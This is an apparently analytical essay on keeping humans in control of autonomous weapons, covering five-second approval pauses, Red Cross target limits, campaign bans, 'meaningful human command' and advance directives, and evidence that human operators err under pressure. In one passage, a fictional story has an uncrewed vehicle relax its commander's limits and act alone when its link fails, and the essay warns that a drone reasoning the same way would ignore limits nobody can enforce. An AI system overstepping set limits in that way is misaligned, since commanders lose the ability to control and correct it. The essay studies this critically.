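| Predictable behaviour | Mostly, though chaff fooled USS Jarrett's gun | Partly: the pilot chose the target, but people near it can move |
| Someone who answers for the result | In principle, the ship's captain | In principle, the pilot and whoever ordered the strike |

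The conditions depend on each other. Human Rights Watch points out that a kill switch gives only as much control as the operator has time to use. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* says the training is needed because users who don't understand both the weapon and the place where it will work can't predict what it will do. Even a weapon that meets all five conditions can go wrong. A 2019 working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross called supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off "absolute minimum requirements" and warned that even timely intervention "is no panacea".

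Supporters disagree about what to do with a weapon that leaves its operator too little time. Some would slow it down, some would restrict what it can target and where it can be used, and some would keep it out of service.

### Slowing the machine

Militaries may need to design and use autonomous weapons "at human speed", according to *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), imagines an intelligence officer aboard a destroyer in the South China Sea. A computer has combined satellite images, intercepted signals and records of past movements, and reports with 94 per cent confidence that a fast attack craft is closing on an aircraft carrier group. The officer has time to read the score, but not to ask what is in the other six per cent or whether the intercepted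 signal really comes from the vessel in the picture. The officer approves the strike, and Viteznik concludes that the human was in the loop "in name only".

She proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Congress would write this into law as the default for attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. The services could require longer pauses where there are many civilians or the target is especially ambiguous. Commanders could waive the pause when a mission required it, but according to the longer ARI paper they would have to notify Congress, much as the government already does for covert action. The same paper also proposes that suppliers document, before they win a contract, what data they trained a system on, how it fails and where it should not be used.

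ARI wants human approval to become the norm, with fully autonomous fire as an exception that somebody has to justify. A law that required only a pause would achieve much less, because it would leave the operator with only a veto, and an operator who was busy with something else would in effect have approved the attack.

The law would exempt defences against incoming munitions. In the earlier timing example, a five-second pause would have made the crew facing the faster missile miss its chance to launch. But the exemption would also cover the crew facing the slower missile, even though that crew had time to spare.

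The exemption also relies on the machine to recognise munitions correctly. In 2003 Patriot systems mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, so a pause that applied to aircraft but not to missiles would not have started. ARI uses one of those shootdowns as its main example of a human only nominally in control, but its rule might not have covered that case.

### What five seconds is worth

ARI takes the lower end of its range from a laboratory study of automated driving by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. On ARI's reading, people who look up at a traffic scene need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of it, and they gain little after about seven. For the upper end, ARI cites Canadian research by David Bryant and David Smith on telling friend from enemy. People were significantly worse at identifying targets when the positions of friendly units reached them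 about ten seconds late. Five seconds lies between these limits.

The driving result applies only in part to weapon operators. A driver looks directly at the road, where hazards are usually visible, while an operator looks at symbols drawn by a computer, which may not show what is doubtful about a target. Targets may also be disguised, which is rare on the road. An unsure driver can brake, but holding fire may endanger a ship. However, a trained operator who has been following the situation may need less time than a driver who has just looked up from a phone. The study supports the modest claim that people need a few seconds to take in a scene, but Congress can't use it to determine how long operators need to question a target.

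The evidence for the upper limit is weaker. Bryant and Smith's subjects did worse because their information was old, but an operator who waits five or ten seconds before firing can watch a display that keeps updating. The result is therefore not evidence that a longer pause would harm identification. The risk of waiting depends on the target's speed. In five seconds, a craft doing 40 knots covers about 100 metres, and a missile doing 900 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres.

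If an operator needs one second to notice an alert, two to read the target's type, position and score, and one to press a button, a five-second window leaves one second for thought. In that second the operator may see that the target is outside the permitted zone or on an airliner's route, but can't open the intercepted signal, compare its time and direction with the satellite image and ask an analyst about the difference, as Viteznik's officer wanted to do. For a target that has just appeared, five seconds mostly gives the operator time to approve the attack. Article 36 asks for "deliberative moral reasoning" about each attack, and the proposal falls well short of that.

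An operator who has followed the same target for a minute is much better off, because the five seconds after the recommendation add to what they have already seen. The proposed law counts only from the recommendation, though the useful time begins when the operator first sees the target. It also counts time per engagement rather than per person, so if eight recommendations arrive together and their pauses run at once, one operator has about 0.6 seconds for each.

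ARI concedes that operators need more than time. They also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. ARI also states that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. If that is right, five seconds is too short. Viteznik answers in ARI that five seconds is a minimum, which makes a solution possible but doesn't solve the problem.

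Critics raised a related complaint at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, on 16 September 2026. Witnesses, including Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the concerns. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

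Much of this concern is about software that proposes targets for people to approve. According to ARI, US forces reportedly used such software in the war with Iran, and senators asked Defense Secretary Hegseth about civilian casualties there in March. A five-second pause would hardly affect this work. An analyst who must clear 200 targets in a ten-hour shift already has three minutes for each, and even that may be too short to check whether a building is still a barracks. Here the commander sets the pace by choosing how many targets to strike and how many people will check them.

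### Restricting targets and places

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies less on a person having time to stop each attack. Its 2021 recommendations, reprinted in ICRC (2022), would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, and keep the weapon away from civilians. They would also require effective supervision and timely intervention. The ICRC (2026) repeats these limits and would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict or explain, as well as those that target people.

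In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a draft text from UN talks as a basis for a treaty, but objected that negotiators had left out a ban on weapons that target people and dropped a rule limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while an army uses it to carry soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. A warship's status doesn't change in this way, so it matters less that nobody can check the target again just before the strike. The ICRC renewed its appeal to states on 18 November in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

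These limits do more than supervision to make such weapons tolerable. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), human operators who can intervene supervise almost all present autonomous weapons in real time. It counts close-in guns and active protection systems among those that let the user cancel or suspend an attack. The operators of these systems have a switch to do so but rarely have time to use it, so the systems are tolerable mainly because they shoot at projectiles.

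The same paper doesn't treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. If a Ukrainian drone loses its link and finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot marked, the ICRC's limits would therefore not apply, even though nobody can abort the strike.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar division by place, based on his combat experience. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but rejects them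 in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks a soldier can weigh the context in a way that a machine can't.

His own case is weak evidence for human judgement, because a human with good information got it wrong. Another five seconds would probably not have helped, since every source agreed. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, and he wants machines to inform the decision without making it. His case is stronger evidence for human accountability, because he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done.

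Human Rights Watch doubts that restrictions on where weapons can be used will last. States that acquired cluster munitions repeatedly used them in cities and towns, although defenders of the weapons had argued that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert. The Phalanx has also moved from ships to bases on land, though it still fires at munitions there. A small drone that can recognise vehicles is easier to move than a gun, and a programmer can change its list of targets.

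### Keeping the weapon out of service

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, would ban weapons that don't allow meaningful human control. The examples in its policy are weapons that users can't limit to a certain area or length of time, and weapons that could change their own mission limits without human approval. The coalition would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control, and regulate the rest.

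Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the targeting of people by such weapons as reducing them to data points and calls it an affront to human dignity. This is the reason for banning weapons that target people, and it would still apply if an operator had a full minute to stop the weapon. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths may not share this objection, and would want to know whether the machine makes more mistakes than soldiers do.

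The next table shows how the proposals would treat four uses of weapons.

| Use | Five-second pause | Red Cross limits | Campaign's bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun fires at missiles | Exempt | Allowed with supervision | Allowed under human control |
| Drone without a link finishes a strike on a vehicle its pilot marked | No effect, because the pilot chose the target | Outside the definition | Probably outside the definition |
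| Drone without a link searches an area for tanks | Needs a waiver | Not allowed, because nobody can intervene | Depends on whether the user can limit area and time |
| Drone without a link searches for soldiers | Needs a waiver | Banned | Banned |

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. The campaign also worries that negotiators are playing down the wider importance of human control by concentrating on compliance with existing law.

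### An opponent who doesn't wait

Viteznik, writing for ARI, raises the main military objection herself, which is that a five-second minimum will put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. She replies that American forces already work with delays, since their networks pass on some data late and even Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. This shows that armed forces can work with some delay, but it doesn't establish that a five-second minimum would be acceptable. The pause would add to the delay in the data, and Viteznik puts the supervisors' few seconds in the low single digits, so a five-second rule could more than double them.

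A better reply is that five seconds often makes little difference. Viteznik's destroyer faces a boat that moves 100 metres in that time. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, who argues that a person can often authorise the target without much delay while the missile guides itself. The reply fails when two armed machines meet at close range and survival depends on firing first, because a drone that waits five seconds will usually lose to one that doesn't.

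Waivers are meant for such cases, but they weaken the rule where the pressure to drop it is greatest. In a war with an opponent as capable as China, commanders could plausibly claim that most missions needed a waiver. ARI would still consider it progress if removing the human became a deliberate choice that someone had to justify to Congress.

Speed is also less useful if the machine can be fooled. ARI warns that an enemy who can predict an autonomous weapon's behaviour can exploit it, for instance with objects the software misreads. A force that fires without pausing may then waste its ammunition on decoys and run out before its opponent does. But a person with five seconds to intervene may do no better against a good decoy.

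A treaty could remove the disadvantage by binding both sides, if each could trust the other to comply. Inspectors can count launchers, but a five-second pause would be difficult to verify because it exists only in software, and a programmer could delete it after the inspectors left.

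## The view that human judgement belongs before the action

If five seconds is too short to judge an attack, people could make their judgements earlier, when they have time to think. On this view, they control a fast weapon by deciding in advance what it is for, where and against what it may act, and when it must stop. The machine then carries out those decisions, as soldiers carry out orders when their general cannot see them. Supporters call this meaningful human command. An Aegis crew that writes firing rules before a deployment already works partly in this way.

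### Orders that leave out the method

Military commanders have long had to direct people they can't watch. Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates an objective and trusts them to reach it without asking for further instructions. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called this approach "a management of trust", according to C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019).

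Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend mission command to machines. They trace it to the Prussian army of some 150 years ago and note that NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. It starts with the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. The commander also sets limits and says how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates work out the rest with disciplined initiative, acting independently towards the goal within those limits. Australian doctrine makes this a duty. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed should look for a ford without waiting for orders, but may not cross into a sector the commander has closed.

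Hepworth and colleagues object to meaningful human control because a supervisor who can step in at any moment needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and slows down a machine bought for its speed. They also think it gets wrong how armed forces assign responsibility. Meaningful human control depends on whether one operator understood the weapon and could stop it, while they would place accountability in the whole military unit, including its orders, training, doctrine and chain of command. Stop Killer Robots (2026) responded to similar language in UN talks by saying that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control of the weapon. A unit can answer for a badly written order, but it is less clear who in the unit answers when the order was sound and the machine did something unexpected.

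Mission command also relies on qualities that machines may lack. In a 2020 paper published by the Association of the U.S. Army, Robert Bunker pointed out that the theorists of mission command had only humans in mind. He wrote that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". He judged that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change those four mixed verdicts to "yes", though they limit understanding to "functional confidence" and initiative to what the machine's bounds allow. They base the change partly on recent advances in AI and partly on a fictional story they wrote in which the machine behaves well. The story explains what they mean but is not evidence that a real machine would behave that way.

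### The evacuation vehicle

In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Aircraft can't come because of nearby anti-aircraft weapons, so the commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to get the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, one under trees where debris may block the way, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow.

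The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit. If leaving the route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off.

The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports this. The commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message about the detour fails to get through. It sends another saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead. It then relaxes its limits and takes the detour. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves. The soldier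 reaches the surgeons.

If the journey is expected to take 40 minutes, the 5 per cent limit is 2 minutes, and the detour adds 2 minutes 48 seconds. Stopping for 2 minutes to wait for the link would have used up the whole allowance with the tree still in front of the vehicle. The story is persuasive because almost any human driver would have gone on when delay could kill the soldier and a short detour put few other people at risk.

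Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a certain zone and tells it to ask before following a tank more than 500 metres outside. A tank drives 700 metres out, into a village, and the link fails. If the drone reasons as the vehicle did, it will conclude that the commander wanted tanks destroyed and follow, ignoring the limit just when nobody can enforce it. The US directive, by contrast, would require the drone to break off, because it can't get further input.

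Hepworth and colleagues treat the late approval as ordinary mission command, since human subordinates also act first and explain later. The approval lets the commander take over the rest of the journey, but it could not have prevented the detour. If the vehicle had hit a mine there, the commander would have learned of the decision and its result at the same time.

In the order, the commander said when to send a notification but not what to do if it failed. One more sentence would fix this, and it should be different for an ambulance than for a weapon. The orders in the table are invented.

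| Situation | Evacuation vehicle | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| A change within the limits | Carry on and report | Carry on and report |
| A limit reached, link working | Ask, and prepare the detour | Ask, and hold fire |
| A limit reached, no answer in 30 seconds | Detour, adding up to 10 per cent in all | Break off the attack |
| No way to stay within 10 per cent | Stop under cover and keep calling | Does not arise |

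A commander who gives orders like these has decided in advance what happens in the dead zone, and the machine doesn't have to infer which limits matter.

### Directives written in advance

An earlier version of the idea, in Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), relies on decisions written down in advance. The paper starts from situations in which a person can't usefully pay attention in real time, because many machines act at once, or they act too fast, or they act so slowly, as on a long undersea patrol, that the person's mind wanders. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows a solution from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have written advance care directives refusing treatments such as tube feeding, which other people act on if the patient later becomes unable to decide.

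An advance control directive would do the same for a machine. It would describe the machine and its weak points, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and cover safety procedures, damaged machines and the records to keep for later review.

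The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators in a simulator. They could slow a fast weapon down enough to follow each step. At one-sixtieth of real speed, an eight-second engagement lasts eight minutes, long enough to stop and debate it. They could also corrupt the sensor data and delay the messages, as existing war-gaming software can, to see where the orders go wrong. The directive would also have to cover failures to act. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help if helping gives away its position.

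In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient was badly informed or discussed it only once. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, who have not truly authorised a machine's actions if someone withheld relevant facts. A signature alone is not enough, for example when a captain signs forty pages ten minutes before launch.

The two versions treat the fallen tree differently. Hepworth and colleagues leave the method to the machine and let it depart from a limit to serve the purpose. Devitt's machine could not depart from the actions its commander had authorised, so it could take the detour only if the directive covered a blocked track with no communications link. Devitt's approach suits weapons better, but it makes the machine less able to cope with events the directive did not foresee. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased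 plan nearly led the British to disaster, and the Prussian general Moltke's warning that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force.

Evidence from medicine also counts against the idea. *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* reports criticism that doctors often don't have a patient's advance directive at hand, or find its instructions too broad or too specific for the case. *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan* cites a review of 80 systematic reviews, covering 1,660 studies, that found only limited and low-quality evidence of benefit. Results were better for people with dementia, for whom planning was associated with fewer hospital admissions.

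Some of these failures have no military counterpart, because a directive loaded into a weapon can't be mislaid. Instructions that don't fit the case are a bigger problem for a weapon than for a doctor, because the doctor can call the patient's family. Defenders of medical planning want clinicians to record the context behind a patient's wishes, as *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* argues they should. A commander's intent gives a human subordinate similar context, but it helps a machine only if the machine can use it to interpret an order correctly.

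Devitt knows this evidence and replies that people can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defence. She argues that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, but not that any particular weapon is justified. The analogy with patients' directives is weakest on consent, because patients sign for their own bodies, while the people in a weapon's target area have not agreed to its directive.

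### Limits in the UN talks

The GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts, drafted a list of similar limits in its *Rolling text* (2025). Under the draft, states should restrict a weapon's types of target, its area, how long it operates and how many engagements it may carry out by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. States should also make sure that somebody can switch it off in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon that deactivates itself on a timer could meet this last requirement even if nobody can switch it off.

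The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with changes to the draft. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it did not read the text's references to control and human judgement as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

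A list of limits gives a commander control only if the weapon behaves predictably within them, it can detect when circumstances have moved outside them, and its permission expires.

### Predictable behaviour

A commander doesn't need to foresee every move. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an AI system's actions may be impossible, and aim instead to shape its choices with constraints and preferences. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. That quirk is harmless, and soldiers might grow fond of it. But a drone with a quirk that made it prefer targets near buildings would also stay within its limits if its zone included a town, and the commander would learn of the quirk only after it had caused damage.

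Testing reveals some of a weapon's faults but can miss rare ones. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent simulated engagements, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At an error rate of 0.3 per cent, a force that used the weapon 200 times would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰).

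A weapon's error rate in simulator tests is a good guide to its error rate in war only if the war resembles the simulator. War differs from the simulator when something surprising happens, because testers can only simulate what they have thought of. An enemy who finds a situation in which the weapon fails will also try to create it as often as he can, and the average error rate from the tests will then no longer mean much.

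A system that keeps learning may also no longer match the one that engineers tested. In the evacuation story, engineers certify the vehicle months beforehand, but after the mission it reviews its own performance and improves itself, so the certificate applies to software the vehicle no longer runs. The UN draft would have had states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. With neural networks, identifying those changes is hard without repeating the tests, so the safer rule is to freeze the software during operations and test each new version.

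Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The draft still required them to be able to anticipate and control the effects "adequately". The deleted words would have given those responsible more to check, since a commander may expect a weapon to work without being able to trace why it does.

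### Knowing when the plan no longer fits

A weapon can easily count its shots or read a clock. It can also check whether it is inside its zone, unless someone is jamming or faking its navigation signals. Checking that the vehicle ahead is a tank or that no civilians are nearby is much harder, because the weapon has to recognise objects and people, and the same sensors and software that might make a mistake also have to detect it.

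Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports with 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. The figure measures how closely the image matches what the robot learned in training. In fog, the robot may identify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy can put up cardboard wheels to fool it. If the commander had ordered it to fire only above 90 per cent confidence, firing in either case would comply with the order.

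A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one in ten objects in the area is a truck, and the camera reports "truck" for 95 per cent of trucks and 5 per cent of everything else. When it reports a truck, the chance that the object is a truck is about 68 per cent. If a heat sensor with the same error rates also reports a truck, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. The second figure holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. An enemy who puts a heater behind a cardboard truck fools both sensors, but the robot still calculates a 98 per cent chance that the truck is real.

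Unexpected changes are harder to deal with, because nobody can list every change that ought to stop an attack. Devitt notes that some researchers compare a machine's difficulty in knowing when it is unreliable to the problem in cognitive science of working out which facts are relevant, which may be unsolvable. A commander can reduce the difficulty by choosing places where little can change and by attacking only objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC recommends. A decoy shaped like a warship could still draw fire, but wasting a missile does much less harm than hitting a bus.

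### Permission that runs out

A timer does not have to recognise anything, so it is the hardest of these safeguards to fool, but the commander still has to choose how long it should run. Suppose a drone will search a zone for tanks, and the nearest civilian traffic is 10 km away and moves at 40 km/h. Civilians could reach the zone in 15 minutes without the commander knowing, so the timer should run no longer than that. If a ship has seen no airliner within 30 km of its firing zone, the limit is about two minutes, because an airliner flies at 240 metres a second. The ship's crew can keep renewing the permission because their radar still shows the sky, but a commander who has lost contact with a drone usually can't.

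A time limit on permission to fire has its own risks. An enemy who knows the limit can wait for it to pass. If a defensive gun's permission ends during an attack, the ship is left exposed, so its crew may prefer a warning and a quick way to extend the permission. A limit on the number of engagements works better against flaws that tests have missed, because it caps the damage even before anyone understands the cause. If a learning system has started to mistake buses for armoured vehicles, a limit of two engagements would stop it, but only after it had attacked two buses.

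Directives should expire as well. Devitt expects militaries to build up a library of them, which would save work each time they used a weapon again. But an officer in a hurry could then reuse last year's directive for a coast where the ferry routes have changed.

### Minutes and seconds

The evacuation vehicle's commander had time to compare three routes, hear the order repeated, agree to a change of speed and approve the detour. In the earlier timing example, a crew facing a supersonic missile had about 4.5 seconds before launch, too little time for any of those exchanges. Every "ask me first" in the order would have to become "fire" or "hold fire" before the missile appeared. The vehicle seems well commanded largely because it can ask its commander what to do, and a fast weapon has no time to ask.

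The preparation transfers better to machine-speed combat. Hepworth and colleagues list two-way communication as a requirement, and much of it can happen before launch, when the machine confirms the human's intent and shows its plans. For a firing rule, a rehearsal with recorded tracks serves the same purpose.

Speed may make prior judgement easier to defend, because little changes in a few seconds. If a crew switches a gun on when it sees missiles coming and off two minutes later, the crew's information is still fresh when the gun fires, even though nobody could stop an individual shot. By the time a slow drone has searched for an hour, its operators' information is old. A fast gun can have the same problem if its crew leaves it in automatic mode, as USS Jarrett's crew did.

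Critics answer that the commander has still not chosen what to hit. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes the Red Cross's point that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A ship's captain may accept this, because almost anything flying low at 900 metres a second is a missile. But in a town, the target description "any armed man in this street" covers a policeman and a shopkeeper guarding the door, neither of whom the commander saw before approving it.

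In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) go further and argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the laws of war better than people do. One possible reason is that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill, such as a man asleep beside his rifle. A commander could write an exception for sleeping soldiers into the directive, but the weapon would then spare every sentry who lay down and kept still, whether or not he was asleep.

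## The view that human intervention often makes results worse

Soldiers who sometimes show mercy also kill people they should have spared, especially when they are tired, frightened or rushed. Some writers conclude that an operator who intervenes during a fast engagement will often do more harm than good, and that armed forces should limit live intervention.

### The soldier critics have in mind

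Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes.

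Heller takes one of his examples from Human Rights Watch, in which children at play point realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. Human Rights Watch thinks a human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine could not. Heller replies that the soldier has to read her face correctly, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are no threat and lower his rifle in time. He adds that the soldier could easily shoot if he is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and if the boys are fifteen.

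Two of the experiments Heller cites come close to machine-speed combat. In the first, operators of the Patriot air defence system watched aircraft that behaved partly like friends and partly like enemies. They made different decisions from the same evidence depending on its order, because they held on to misleading early information even after better information arrived. In the second, trained officers from a ship's air defence team judged incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they best remembered the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

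Other studies measured the effects of fear, fatigue and weapons. Police officers whom researchers had made anxious made the wrong decision about whether to shoot almost 20 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as calmer officers, and some of the people they shot were surrendering. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands.

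Training seems to help little. Heller cites US and Canadian military reviews that found that neither warning people about these biases nor giving them feedback reliably removes them. Getting people to think slowly and deliberately does work, but combat seldom leaves time for that.

These experiments are good evidence that people under pressure make predictable mistakes, but weaker evidence that machines would do better, because none of them gave a machine the same task. Heller predicts, based on improving sensors and software, that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He accepts that some situations, such as the one with the toy guns, may need human understanding. Ramos rejects the prediction for close ground combat, where he thinks more data and computing power will not give machines judgement.

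Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the researcher M.L. Cummings. Before a battle, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can complete the mission at least as well as human soldiers. The people who certify a weapon have the same mental limits as those who would supervise it, but they can sleep first, take their time and argue with each other. To compare the weapon with soldiers, they need error rates for both.

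### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, published *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* in the college's online journal, War Room, on 12 September 2024. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and they hide the ones they miss in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

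Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras argue that people can't use their strengths if they have to work at a machine's pace. They therefore dispute the idea that people and machines will do better together than apart because they are good at different things. They expect performance to deteriorate in three steps.

First, more sensors, large numbers of autonomous systems and closer links between them create more decisions, which are also more complicated and must be made sooner.

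A queue forms when software recommends targets faster than people can check them and they can't slow it down. Suppose software recommends a target every 10 seconds and an officer needs 12 seconds to check one. After an hour, the officer has checked 300 of 360, and a new recommendation has to wait 12 minutes. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers 8 km in that time, so a missile may hit an empty road even if the officer checked the target carefully. Each check takes only 2 seconds too long, but the delay keeps growing for as long as recommendations arrive at this rate.

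In the third step, people improvise to clear the queue. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without checking, or change the system's settings without permission. An officer could mark urgent decisions as routine, hide some of the data to make the screen easier to read, or let the software handle more cases by itself. Each change shortens the queue at one desk, but other parts of the system rely on the old settings, and the people who run them don't know about the change.

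Human involvement does not always make results worse than the machine's own. An officer who approves everything only adds some delay and a false impression that somebody is checking. A person does harm only by cancelling a correct decision, acting too late or damaging the system's settings. Heller has one famous case of the first kind, the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from Aegis. He uses it as an example both of people seeking evidence for what they already believe and of too little trust in a machine. Both descriptions fit, which suggests that such labels are more useful for explaining a disaster afterwards than for predicting when an operator will be wrong.

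As real-world evidence, Hill and Gerras cite two users of Lavender, software Israel used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he contributed nothing but a stamp of approval. The other said the targets never ended and another 36,000 were always waiting. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine report that Lavender was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Removing the first user would have saved 20 seconds per target without correcting those errors.

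### When a person becomes an impediment

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, has described how limits on human speed and accuracy could each make a person an impediment. While in office, he said the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, according to the NZ Herald. In January 2021, as vice-chairman of a US panel on AI, he said autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than people, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Hot Air, *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel*, 2021).

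A navy can test the first condition by timing its operators. If an incoming missile leaves 4.5 seconds before the ship must fire, and an operator needs ten to judge a track, waiting for the operator makes things worse. Testing the second condition requires error rates for people and machines doing the same job. Work sometimes spoke as though he had those rates. Breaking Defense (2019) reported his complaint that year that campaigners for a ban were willing to accept more civilian casualties. That is true only if his hypothesis is correct.

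He wanted people to keep responsibility. His proposed rules, CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), start from an agreement among states that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. He worried more about software that tells people when to fire, especially nuclear missiles, than about robot weapons.

### What the Afghan figures measure

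The best-known figures on human error come from CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations. It found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases soldiers hit their intended targets but had mistaken civilians for fighters. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. One seemed to be carrying a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four.

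People misidentify their own side too. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 per cent) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These figures show that human decisions to fire can still kill civilians, but they don't measure how often soldiers decide wrongly. If misidentification causes half of all casualties, soldiers might be wrong in one decision out of ten or one out of a thousand, depending on how many times they fired correctly or held their fire. The figures also don't measure how often a machine would have made the same mistakes. A camera trained to recognise rifles might have recognised the sickles or reported four armed men.

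The setting also matters, so a soldier's record in Kunar is a poor guide to whether a ship's operator should be able to stop a gun from shooting at a missile. Soldiers in Afghanistan were looking for fighters without uniforms among farmers, often with minutes or hours to decide. CNAS (2015) expected armed forces to introduce autonomous weapons first where there are few civilians, such as under the sea or in the air.

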